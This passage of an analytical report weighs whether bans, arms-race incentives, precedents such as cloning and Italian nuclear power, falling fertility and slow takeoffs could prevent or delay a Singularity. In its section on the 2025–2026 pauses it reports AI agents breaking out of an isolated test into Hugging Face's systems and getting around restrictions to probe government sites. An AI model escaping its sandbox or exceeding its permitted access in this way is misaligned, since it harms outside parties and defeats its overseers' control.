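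In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gives the most careful version, which he calls the "technological completion conjecture": if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Society may neglect a technology for a long time, but general progress in instruments and understanding keeps making it easier to develop, until a tiny effort is enough. People may also reach the same capability by an indirect route.

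Suppose a forbidden project would cost $100 billion today, and progress elsewhere halves the cost every five years. After 50 years it would cost about $98 million, and after 100 years about $95,000. At first only a few governments and companies could afford to defy the ban, but after a century a person with a well-paid job could too.

Bostrom's condition covers science and technology in general, so it would still be met if only AI research ended. Chip designers, mathematicians and neuroscientists would carry on, and their work would keep making AI easier to build. But he says the conjecture could be false if some technology were physically possible yet too difficult for even an unlimited effort, or if people were able to develop it but never did while other research continued. A permanently successful ban on superhuman AI would be an example of the second case, so anyone who cites the conjecture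 to show that such a ban must fail is assuming their conclusion. Bostrom adds that people need not use a capability once they have it. He also gives no dates, so the conjecture would still be true if a ban held for five hundred years and then failed.

### What a rival gains

Vinge's argument needs a rival who is better off building the machine. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, examined this with some simple games. In an ordinary arms race, each of two players can spend one unit on weapons, and a player who has more than the other takes ten units from them. It always pays to build, whatever the other player does. Grace then changed the game so that building might destroy everything, in which case both players lose ten units. If p is the probability of destruction, your expected results are:

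| | Rival builds | Rival doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −1 − 10p | 9 − 20p |
| You don't build | −10 | 0 |

Grace worked out the case where p is 50 per cent. Building alone then yields −1, which is worse than not building, but if the rival builds, it is better to build too (−6 instead of −10). Each player therefore wants to do whatever the other does. With the same payoffs, building is always the better choice if p is below 45 per cent, and never is if p is above 90 per cent. Grace points out that the payoffs are invented, so the real thresholds could be anywhere.

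Each player's choice in this game depends on what it believes about p. If one government puts p at 60 per cent and its rival puts it at 10 per cent, the rival will build regardless, and the frightened government then does better by building too. This supports Vinge, because the most optimistic player determines what the others do. His claim about governments in deadly fear is harder to defend. If they all put p at 95 per cent, none of them gains by going first, and a treaty would only confirm that each already preferred not to build.

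Between those extremes, a ban could hold or fail depending on whether each side trusts the other to keep it. Grace also notes that countries with quite different cultures have often become cautious about the same technologies without explicitly agreeing to.

A government could also ban superhuman AI but still allow less capable AI that reads scans, writes software and guides missiles. Vinge wrote about the advantage of "every advance in automation", but a country with this ban would give up only the extra advantage of superhuman systems, which might still be enormous.

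### Scarce chips and secret laboratories

If a single defector can break a ban, the ban has to restrain everybody. In 1993 the defector could have been a clever programmer with a fast computer. Today the most capable models come from data centres that use as much electricity as a town, and only a handful of companies can make the chips. A country that refused to sign a treaty would therefore gain little unless it had its own chip industry or a supplier willing to break the rules, and few governments have either.

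Those governments could cheat. AI Impacts' *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* concedes that governments and companies will do things most people consider wrong if they think they can get away with it, for example by acting in secret. A large data centre is difficult to conceal, but inspectors who find one still have to determine what its chips are being used for.

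Better software would make a ban easier to evade every year. Suppose that training a superhuman AI would take 100,000 of today's chips. If software efficiency tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume it has been, about 400 chips would be enough after five years and two after ten. If the ban also closed the laboratories, and efficiency grew by only 30 per cent a year, training would still take about 27,000 chips after five years, 7,000 after ten and 500 after twenty. So a ban that covers only hardware might hold for less than a decade, while one that also slows research might hold for two or three decades. A ban could last much longer if training requires some minimum amount of computing, however good the software, but nobody knows whether such a minimum exists or how large it would be.

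Some people think a long ban would need a world police state. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* attributes this fear to Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, who worry that research would move to countries with laxer rules and that better algorithms would eventually allow people to build AGI on a personal computer. The essay answers that nothing of the kind has happened with other technologies. That is reassuring about lax countries, but less so about personal computers, because new research doesn't keep shrinking nuclear reactors the way better algorithms could keep reducing the computing power AGI needs.

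### Technologies that people left alone

Grace argues against inevitability mainly by listing technologies that seem to have substantial value but that people have developed or adopted far more slowly than they could have, because of worries about safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and much medical research. The American drug regulator, for instance, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

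A technology can be delayed even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though around 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses. Grace concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought".

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects such cases, and gives rough values for the three that the group has investigated:

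| Technology | Who held back | Since | Estimated value given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | global organisations and large countries | 1974 or 2006 | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | some countries | 1964, 1987 or 2011 | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | drug companies and ethics boards | 1974 | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives in the COVID-19 pandemic |

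These are good counterexamples to the idea that people always adopt a valuable technology as soon as they can, but weaker evidence that people can refuse one forever. AI Impacts treated all three cases as still continuing in 2023, when the oldest was about sixty years old, so we don't know how long they will last. The strep A ban did end after about thirty years, so it was only a delay.

The list is also biased, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had resisted and did not count failed attempts to stop a technology. It shows that restraint sometimes works for decades, but not how often it works.

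### Human cloning

Human cloning is the best candidate for a technology that the world has stopped. Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, and the news came out in February 1997. According to a chronology by the Center for Public Integrity, President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning in March, the Group of Eight agreed in June on the need to prohibit the cloning of children, and UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration against human cloning in November.

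Countries have never agreed on a binding worldwide ban on human cloning. France and Germany asked the United Nations for one in 2001 (Langlois, 2017, *The global governance of human cloning*). Almost nobody wanted cloned babies, but some countries also wanted to outlaw the cloning of embryos for research, and others wanted to protect it. After four years the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Its wording is so ambiguous that each side could interpret it as it liked. UNESCO then set up a working group, which recommended a treaty in 2008, advised against one in 2009 and recommended one again in 2010. UNESCO dropped the matter in 2011. Its members were more willing to support a ban in 2015, but had made no practical progress towards one when Langlois wrote.

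Many countries have never banned cloning people, yet Greely knew of no genuine cloned child in 2020. Several people had been willing to try. The physicist Richard Seed announced that he would clone a human being, and the doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos said that they had started pregnancies. The Raëlians, a religious group that believed aliens had told them to clone people, claimed 14 births by 2004, but hardly anyone believed them, partly because their company would not allow independent tests.

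Restraint can explain only part of the almost thirty years without a cloned baby, because for most of that time nobody knew how to clone one. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs trying to clone primate embryos, and succeeded with human embryos only in 2013. In 2018 a Chinese group reported the first monkeys cloned by the Dolly method, with six pregnancies and two live births from about 80 embryos. So people have been able to clone a human embryo for about 13 years, and have had good reason to think they could clone a baby for about eight. Delays of that length can happen without any opposition, as when penicillin went undeveloped for 11 years.

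Greely was puzzled that the would-be cloners disappeared just as cloning became feasible. He rejected the comforting explanation that people had listened to the experts, and invited readers to suggest a better one. They may have disappeared partly because cloning a child offers little. The parents get a baby who is not the person they lost, at a high risk to mother and child, and the first country to allow it gains no advantage over its neighbours. Even a government that wanted to copy its best scientists would have to wait twenty-five years for the results.

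Demand for human cloning could still come from people who want spare organs, a much stronger motive than the wish for a copy of oneself. According to Silicon Canals' *Silicon Valley startup backed by Tim Draper pitches growing brainless human clones*, MIT Technology Review has reported that the founder of R3 Bio, which says it is developing animal organs without a brain, signed a letter in 2023 that discussed "body replacement cloning". The company calls any allegation that it intended to create human clones "categorically false".

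Cloning shows that a taboo can hold in many countries at once without a treaty, at least for a while and when little is at stake. It provides almost no evidence for or against Vinge's argument, which is about technologies that give their owners an advantage.

### Nuclear power

Several countries have turned down nuclear power, even though it gives its owners an advantage. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares four of them.

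France embraced nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis and gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from it. The United States never banned reactors, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes after construction had begun. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much. By 2023 American companies had finished or nearly finished only two of the reactors they had started since 1978.

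Germany began no new reactors after 1982. A government of Social Democrats and Greens then decided to close the existing ones gradually, but Angela Merkel's government reversed the decision. Merkel changed her mind after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the last German plants were due to close in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half the plants cost $1.6 billion a year in higher running costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and led to 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit from avoided waste and accidents was about $0.2 billion a year.

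Italy went furthest, closing all four of its reactors by 1990 after voters rejected nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. A new government began planning more reactors in 2008, but 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in 2011, a few months after Fukushima. Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that the Senate voted by 81 to 51 on 23 September 2026 for a law that allows nuclear power to return. Public opinion had shifted by then. A survey in June found about 55 per cent of Italians in favour of new kinds of plant, with support strongest among people too young to remember Chernobyl. The law doesn't authorise any particular reactor, and construction is still years away.

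Italy has postponed nuclear power by about forty years so far, and may postpone it further. The ban outlasted one government that wanted to end it, but began to weaken as the voters who remembered the accident grew old and the country needed more electricity.

Part of that need comes from computing. The Italian government expects data centres to raise demand, and in the United States, technology companies are among the main backers of a nuclear revival. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) describes their role and warns that communities may still refuse to host the plants if they have to bear all the risks.

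The Italian case counts against Vinge's view that no law can withstand a competitive advantage. The government elected in 2008 thought that giving up nuclear power had cost the country more than €50 billion, and voters still rejected nuclear power. But AI Impacts converts that figure into about €1.8 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of 1 per cent of Italy's economy. A country can bear a loss that small for decades, but if AI made a neighbour's economy grow ten times as fast, the loss from forgoing AI would be far larger after only a few years.

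Kurzweil's river comparison also fits Italy's case fairly well. Italy closed its reactors and then became one of Europe's largest importers of nuclear electricity. Its referendums changed where the reactors stood but did not stop France from building more. A Singularity has to begin in only one place, so bans like Italy's in a hundred countries would not prevent it if one other country carried on as France did.

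### The pauses of 2025 and 2026

AI's own record is short so far, but even the most far-reaching of the recent proposals called for a ban with conditions for ending it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, and many of the signatories were well-known AI researchers. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support for doing it.

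Meanwhile, competition discouraged voluntary pauses. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy matches Vinge's argument that if a careful developer stops, a less careful one will do the work instead.

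Both leading companies paused some of their work that summer after an accident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that should have been isolated. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training in which models learn by trial and reward) for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned run of this type until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

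In late September OpenAI stopped again after another agent got around its restrictions. This time it paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, and set no date for resuming. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) reports that the company would wait until it was confident in its new safeguards. OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

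These pauses show that a company frightened by its own systems can stop despite commercial pressure. But each pause covered only one company, and the August ones covered only some of its training. Researchers could keep reading, planning and writing code, so a two-week pause in training may have delayed progress by less than two weeks.

Longer delays require rivals to agree. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" came out in July, and in September Dario Amodei asked for "an extra year or two" in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to only the first on its own, which makes sense if the other two work only when everyone joins. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match the commitment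 on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

Governments have so far offered talks and promises. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November. Such a channel might one day help the two countries check that both are keeping to a shared limit, but by early October they had not agreed on a limit.

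How much would such delays matter if they stopped all progress everywhere? Suppose that at the end of 2026 the Singularity has an 80 per cent chance of ever happening and, if it is going to happen, a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year. A complete stop delays the start of that hazard and leaves everything else as it was:

| Length of the stop | Singularity by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 | ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
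| none | 26% | 73% | 80% | 80% |
| two weeks | 26% | 73% | 80% | 80% |
| two years | 15% | 71% | 80% | 80% |
| forty years | 0% | 0% | 77% | 80% |

The August pauses would not noticeably change any forecast even if the whole world had joined them. Amodei's two-year delay would nearly halve the probability for 2030 but barely change the one for 2050. A stop as long as Italy's would make every forecast for the first half of the century wrong but leave most of the probability for 2100. Grace complains that people who discuss AI treat any temporary delay as no delay at all. The second column shows why that is a mistake, at least for anyone who wants to use the two years.

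Only a permanent stop, or one that led to something else permanent, would change the last column. Neither the pauses of 2026 nor the proposed prohibition was meant to do either. A temporary worldwide stop would have to come soon to affect the earliest forecasts. The United Nations took four years to produce a non-binding declaration on cloning, a subject on which most governments already agreed. At that speed, negotiations on AI that began in September 2026 would finish in September 2030.

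## When slowing amounts to preventing

If something could permanently rule out a Singularity while it is delayed, each year of delay slightly lowers the probability that it ever happens. Slowing the change itself can also amount to preventing a Singularity, because a change that takes long enough may not deserve the name.

### Two hazards in a race

Let h be the hazard rate of the Singularity, and c the hazard rate of an event that rules it out permanently. If both rates stay constant, the probability that the Singularity comes first is

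P(ever) = h / (h + c)

Suppose h is 2 per cent a year and c is 0.2 per cent. In every year that both are still possible, the Singularity is ten times as likely as the other event, so it comes first in ten cases out of eleven, and P(ever) is 91 per cent. If social obstacles cut h to 1 per cent, P(ever) falls to 83 per cent, and if they cut it to 0.2 per cent, P(ever) falls to 50 per cent. Halving h always halves the odds, but this lowers P(ever) by only about 8 percentage points when the odds are ten to one, compared with about 17 when they are even.

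A temporary stop has a similar effect. If nothing can bring on the Singularity for D years, P(ever) is multiplied by e^(−cD), the chance that no closing event happens during the stop. With the same figures, a two-year stop lowers P(ever) from 90.9 to 90.5 per cent, a forty-year stop to 84 per cent and a five-hundred-year stop to 33 per cent.

These results assume that c never changes. If the danger instead disappears after a century, P(ever) rises from 50 to 84 per cent when both rates are 0.2 per cent. Slowness therefore lowers P(ever) most when the danger lasts as long as the delay.

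Nobody has measured c. A rate of 0.2 per cent a year means an 18 per cent chance per century, which may not seem too high to someone who worries about nuclear war. But most wars, plagues and depressions wouldn't count towards c, because people could start again afterwards.

### Collapse and recovery

In a comment that Hanson collected in 1998, the novelist David Brin thought humanity had three options: some form of singularity, self-destruction, or a retreat into a more traditional society that discourages the exploration leading to the other two. Vinge replied that self-destruction was quite plausible, and that the peaceful 1990s might be a short pause before weapons of mass destruction became widely available. He expected a traditional society to have its own collapses.

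He returned to the subject in a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, he thought the most probable scenario without a Singularity was the "Wheel of Time", a repeating cycle of catastrophe and recovery. Its heroes would be archaeologists and people who recover lost software from the rubbish.

The Wheel of Time, in which civilisation repeatedly rises and falls, would prevent the Singularity only under particular conditions. Suppose that each time civilisation rises, it has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the Singularity before it falls. If it always recovers, the chance of a Singularity within twenty turns is 88 per cent, even if each turn takes a thousand years. If one collapse in a hundred is permanent, the probability of ever reaching the Singularity is 92 per cent, and if one in ten is permanent, it is 53 per cent. The share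 of collapses that are permanent matters far more than how often civilisation collapses.

History gives some support to the hope of recovery. Anders Sandberg, another contributor in 1998, pointed out that people have lost individual techniques, such as the recipe for Roman concrete, but that practical knowledge has grown over several millennia despite the fall of many civilisations. He thought a global disaster would be only a temporary setback unless it profoundly changed how societies work. However, none of those civilisations had used up the coal and oil near the surface, and none depended on anything as hard to rebuild as a chip factory, so past recoveries are good evidence that knowledge survives but weaker evidence that an industrial economy could restart.

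Vinge agreed with Sandberg that physical destruction would probably have little effect on technical progress. One of the few developments he thought really deadly was a hard takeoff during an arms race, with two states each convinced that the first to build a superhuman mind would win. But that extinction would result from the Singularity, so it doesn't belong in c.

### A ban that never ends

A worldwide ban on superhuman AI could prevent the Singularity without a catastrophe, but only if it never lapsed. Suppose a ban has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year. It would last a century on average, and then the race would resume. If c, the yearly chance of something final happening, is 0.2 per cent, there is a one in six chance that it happens while the ban is in force, and a five in six chance that the ban only delays the Singularity.

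Human institutions decay because founders die and their successors want different things. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove this cause of decay. A machine's goals are data, which it can copy and check for errors indefinitely. An institution run by such machines could pursue its founders' aims for millions of years, and one of those aims could be to prevent anything more intelligent from emerging. In 1998, Brin was writing a novel in which conservative robots might hold back a human singularity for thousands of years.

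The clearest way for a social obstacle to become permanent is for a government to enforce it with AGI. That rules out any government that wants to stay well away from superhuman machines, since it would first need most of what it forbids. The government would also have to gain control of the whole world after human-level AI arrived and before anyone went further. Chalmers allowed decades for that interval, but a software-only intelligence explosion might leave months. So the danger of permanent lock-in may be small for now and become large only briefly, when the Singularity is close. Even if lock-in happened, a world governed permanently by millions of human-level machines might already be very different from what most people expect.

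### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Research could also fade away without a collapse or a ban. Women in rich countries now have fewer than two children on average, too few to keep the population steady without immigration. Geruso and Spears explain that population size matters for progress because "ideas come from people" and everyone benefits from the total stock of ideas. If two people tell each other one idea each, both end up with two ideas.

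Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, worked out what happens if the population shrinks for ever. In his simplest model, the growth rate of knowledge A is proportional to the number of people, which falls at a constant rate η from its starting value N₀:

(dA/dt) / A = α × N₀ × e^(−ηt)

Here α measures how productive people are at finding ideas. Knowledge keeps growing, but more slowly each year, and its total future growth is finite. If knowledge and income grow by 1 per cent a year at first and the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, income per person levels off at about 2.7 times its starting level. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

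His second model adds that new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, as several case studies suggest, and growth then fades sooner. The table shows what the two models imply if growth starts at 1 per cent a year:

| Model | Population decline per year | Final income per person | Time for knowledge to rise halfway to its final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas stay equally hard to find | 1% | 2.7 times | 97 years |
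| Ideas stay equally hard to find | 0.5% | 7.4 times | about 250 years |
| Ideas get harder to find | 1% | 1.6–1.9 times | 49–73 years |
| Ideas get harder to find | 0.5% | 1.9–2.5 times | 85–133 years |

The models are about income, but we can apply the same reasoning to the Singularity. Suppose its hazard rate starts at h and falls in proportion to the population, which shrinks at a constant rate η. The total hazard over all future time is then h/η, and the probability that the Singularity ever happens, P(ever), is 1 − e^(−h/η). With a population decline of 1 per cent a year, this is 86 per cent if h starts at 2 per cent, 63 per cent if it starts at 1 per cent, and 18 per cent if it starts at 0.2 per cent. If the Singularity never happens in this model, it is because the number of researchers dwindles, not because of any single event.

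### Hanson's deadline

In Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause*, a post on his blog, Robin Hanson turns falling fertility into a deadline. He assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, that the economy keeps doubling every D years until the population peaks, and that it then halves every H years for ever. The whole period of decline produces only a finite amount of innovation. A growing economy would have produced the same amount in

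T = D × log₂(1 + H/D) years

Hanson puts D at 23.9 years and expects the peak in about 30 years. If women have 1.48 children on average after that, the population halves every 60 years, and T is about 43. That leaves 73 years' worth of innovation at today's pace, however many centuries the decline lasts. With fertility of 1.68 the total is 92 years, and with 1.05 it is 58.

Cheap human-level AI would remove the deadline, because machines could replace the missing people. Hanson thinks building it in time will be "quite a challenge", and he warns that policies to slow AI down will make it harder. If he is right, ordinary social obstacles become much more serious, because a thirty-year delay to AI research, which would normally affect only when the Singularity comes, would use up about two fifths of the 73 years.

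A second post, Overcoming Bias' *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, adds that a shrinking economy also loses economies of scale, so firms patch up complicated systems at rising cost instead of replacing them. Hanson concludes that solutions not found before the decline "will probably never be found". But the post on the deadline calls the same event a pause, and expects innovation to restart after fertility rises again, "plausibly many centuries later". Missing the deadline would therefore probably prevent the Singularity according to the first quote, but only delay it according to the second.

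### Whether the decline would last

The deadline may be later than Hanson supposes. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the economist Dean Spears cited United Nations demographers who expect world population to peak in 2084. Hanson's figures imply a peak in about 2054. Adding thirty years of growth to his middle case gives 103 years' worth of innovation, slightly more than the century he set as an upper limit.

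A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that a smaller economy innovates more slowly but doesn't stop. This is correct if the population falls to a lower level and stays there. In Jones's models, a small but constant population keeps finding ideas, and living standards rise without limit, though ever more slowly if ideas get harder to find. Only a population that keeps shrinking leads to the Empty Planet. A fall from ten billion people to a steady one billion would therefore greatly delay progress but not cap it.

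A permanent decline in population seems unlikely, because some groups have many more children than others. Jones mentions ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, whose fertility has been above seven children per woman in recent decades. Suppose 1 per cent of the world's people belong to communities that grow by 2 per cent a year while everyone else declines by 1 per cent a year. The total falls for about 130 years, to about 40 per cent of its starting size, then regains its old level after about 225 years. This assumes that children keep their parents' habits, which many don't. Jones says that a broader study would have to consider such effects, and that he aims only to show what negative growth would imply if it occurred.

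Managerial Econ's *Declining fertility rates* (2023) quotes Hanson's calculation that a steady average of 1.4 children would make humanity extinct in 1,660 years. He thinks extinction is unlikely but worries that a lost culture of innovation might be hard to restart. That worry is reasonable, since the communities with the most children aren't always the most interested in computer science. But losing that culture would rule out the Singularity only if no society ever revived it, and there would be many centuries in which to try.

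A final catastrophe could happen during the long wait. If c, the chance of one, is 0.2 per cent a year, the chance is 36 per cent over 225 years and 63 per cent over 500. The Singularity can still come late, rather than never, only if civilisation survives long enough to recover, so a long pause matters mostly because it leaves more time for a final catastrophe.

Machines could prevent the pause even if they fell short of human level. If AI made each researcher 1 per cent more productive every year, it would offset a 1 per cent annual fall in the number of researchers. Anthropic reports that its model already leads a quarter of the company's AI research, and both dates for the population peak are still decades away. Falling population is therefore a better reason to doubt a Singularity in the twenty-third century than one in this century.

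### A surge, not a singularity

Max More expected human-level AI to change the world only gradually. In 1998 he denied, for two reasons, that this would amount to a Singularity.

His first point was that human-level AI need not lead quickly to superintelligence. Speeding up a mind doesn't by itself make it better at thinking, and a very fast human mind would still have a limited imagination and have to wait for experimental results. He also pointed out that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and haven't managed to raise it, and he saw no reason why machines should do better. Enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

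More's second reason for expecting "a Surge, not a Singularity" was that a superintelligence would have to act through the rest of the world. It would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Unless advanced robots and molecular manufacturing already existed, physical changes would take time. The new minds would speed up the economy gradually as they joined it. A few would make little difference, and even millions working together would bring fast improvement without a sharp break. He compared this to office computers, which had been common for decades before companies reorganised their work enough for productivity to rise.

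The first reason is the weaker one. Human scientists have had little success in redesigning brains partly because they can't easily edit them or test a new version overnight, while programmers can do both with software. The second is a strong objection to expecting a new world within a month, but a much weaker one to expecting a transformation over twenty or forty years, because the institutions that slow change also take part in it. More himself expected change to accelerate beyond anything people were used to.

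Gregory Benford's argument about a "resistive term", from the same collection, also concerns the shape of the growth curve. The phrase comes from physics, where friction can stop a quantity from growing to infinity. Suppose that the level of technology, x, starts at 1 and grows according to dx/dt = ax². It becomes infinite after 1/a years, or about 33 years if a is 3 per cent. Subtracting a resistive term gives dx/dt = ax² − bx³. Growth then slows as x approaches a/b, and there is no longer a mathematical singularity.

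But if b is a thousandth of a, technology still reaches 500 times its starting level only about two months after it would otherwise have become infinite. If b is half of a, technology merely doubles. Benford was right that some resistance always exists, but we can't tell whether it prevents anything that matters unless we know how large it is.

He also predicted that most of humanity wouldn't take part and would barely notice, so it would be a Singularity for a small group and perhaps for nobody else.

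### Thinking is not enough

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, gave the argument about physical limits its best-known form in *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008). He accepts that nothing in the universe or our minds seems to prevent us from building a machine as intelligent as ourselves, and probably a more intelligent one. He thinks such a machine might well exist by 2045, but that "not much" would happen the day after it appeared.

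Kelly was replying to a scenario in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves a protein design problem in a few more, emails orders to laboratories, and has the parts of a tiny self-assembling machine within two days. He thinks this confuses intelligence with work, and he calls the belief that thought alone solves problems "thinkism". Nobody can find out how cells age by reading everything written about them, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Physicists a thousand times more intelligent would still need a particle collider. Simulations can run faster than nature, but someone has to check them against experiments, and cells grow at their own pace.

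The point about data is sound, but it leaves open how long discovery must take. Suppose a treatment takes ten years to develop, with two years of thinking and four rounds of two-year trials. Instant thought would cut this only to eight years. But a better thinker might choose the trials so well that two rounds were enough, which would cut the total to four years. Running those two rounds side by side, where possible, would cut it to two. Kelly allows for some of this, since he expects a superhuman AI to speed up science and ask questions that no human would ask.

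Kelly's Technium essay moves between three of the four claims about the Singularity. He opens by telling readers not to worry about a Singularity in their lifetime, which is a near-term claim. His arguments are almost all about speed. At the end, he describes the Singularity as an illusion that is always near and never arrives, which sounds like a denial that it will ever come. Yet he then imagines people looking back, after AI has brought benefits that nobody foresaw and took a long time to appreciate, and saying "yes, that was the Singularity."

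### Hard and soft takeoffs

Vinge's own use of "Singularity" allows for such an ending. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) defined a hard takeoff as a transition that takes a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours", without obvious warning signs. A soft takeoff takes years, and people might disagree about exactly when it began and ended. He counted both as forms of the Singularity and listed Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* as an example of the soft kind.

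Vinge dreaded a hard takeoff, which he thought would resemble an avalanche or an earthquake more than a social change and might be beyond any planning. In his reply to More, he wrote that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, recalls a 2008 interview in which Vinge said that if the transition took years, people could do much to shape the outcome. Vinge favoured public research on amplifying human intelligence to make a soft takeoff more likely, since it might help people keep up with events.

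So Vinge would have called at least some surges Singularities, but More, who was criticizing the idea of an overnight transformation, would not. They could have agreed on every date and growth rate and still disagreed about whether a surge was a Singularity.

### How slow is too slow

A change spread over decades can be as deep as a sudden one. An economy that grew by 15 per cent a year would be about 268 times as large after forty years, which would upset the plans of most people who were twenty at the start. The same growth in a month would be a far greater shock, but the resulting world could be much the same as the one reached over forty years.

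However, a definition that ignored speed would cover too much. In a post from the 1998 debate that Finney and colleagues include in their selection, Damien Sullivan argued that companies are already superhuman minds, because they can build aircraft that no single person fully understands. He concluded that, in terms of superhuman achievements, the Singularity had already happened through language, money, writing and law. In another post, Vinge recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference who thought one version of the Singularity had happened centuries ago. If a change that took thousands of years counts as the Singularity, then it has already happened and there is nothing left to predict.

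Here is how three definitions would classify an equally deep transformation at three different speeds, assuming that superhuman AI caused it:

| What the word requires | Over three weeks | Over forty years | Over a thousand years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sudden break, as More used it | Singularity | surge | ordinary progress |
| Change fast and deep enough to overturn earlier expectations about human affairs | Singularity | Singularity | not a Singularity |
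| Any big change that follows superhuman intelligence | Singularity | Singularity | Singularity |

The second row gives the definition this report has used from the start, and its boundary is vague. A change that took eighty years might still be fast enough to overturn parents' expectations for their children, but one that took three hundred probably would not be. Obstacles that slow the change can therefore prevent a Singularity in this sense too, but only by stretching the change over several lifetimes, whereas under More's definition a delay of a few years in the middle of the process is enough.

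Anyone who argues that slow institutions will prevent a Singularity should therefore say how slow the change would be. If it would take forty years, the argument succeeds only under a definition of "Singularity" that requires sudden change. Even then, it gives a forty-year-old no reason to expect the world to be familiar when she is eighty.

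## How published forecasts treat social obstacles

Most published forecasts of advanced AI give a year by which a particular kind of machine will probably exist. Readers have to work out for themselves whether the forecaster allowed for bans, power shortages and reluctant customers. Two forecasters who agree completely about the technology can publish dates decades apart because only one of them allowed for these obstacles.

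### A panel that has to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also questions superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction.

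The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

Multiplying the two factors, as in the earlier formula for dated forecasts, gives the experts' probability as about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. These figures are approximate, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three panellists give AGI before 2100 a probability of 60, 80 and 95 per cent, and place 50, 20 and 60 per cent of that probability before 2050. The medians are 80 and 50 per cent, which multiply to 40 per cent. But the panellists' own probabilities for 2050 are 30, 16 and 57 per cent, with a median of 30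 per cent.

The 80 per cent isn't the probability that AGI will ever arrive either, because it covers only the years before 2100. The other 20 per cent includes AGI that arrives after 2100, AGI that never arrives, and AGI that most of the panel refuses to recognise. The forecast is also about AGI, which is not yet a Singularity, however the panel judges it.

The institute's definition of AGI includes some social conditions. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system wouldn't count if a company used it only for its own research or a government banned its sale. A system that met all the conditions would count even if every hospital refused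 to buy it, so the forecast covers obstacles to building and selling AGI but not slow adoption.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated when AGI will arrive and, separately, the chance that a major government restricts the release of a model. The median year for AGI doesn't show how much delay they expected from governments. Comparing each panellist's two answers would show whether those who expect restrictions also expect AGI later.

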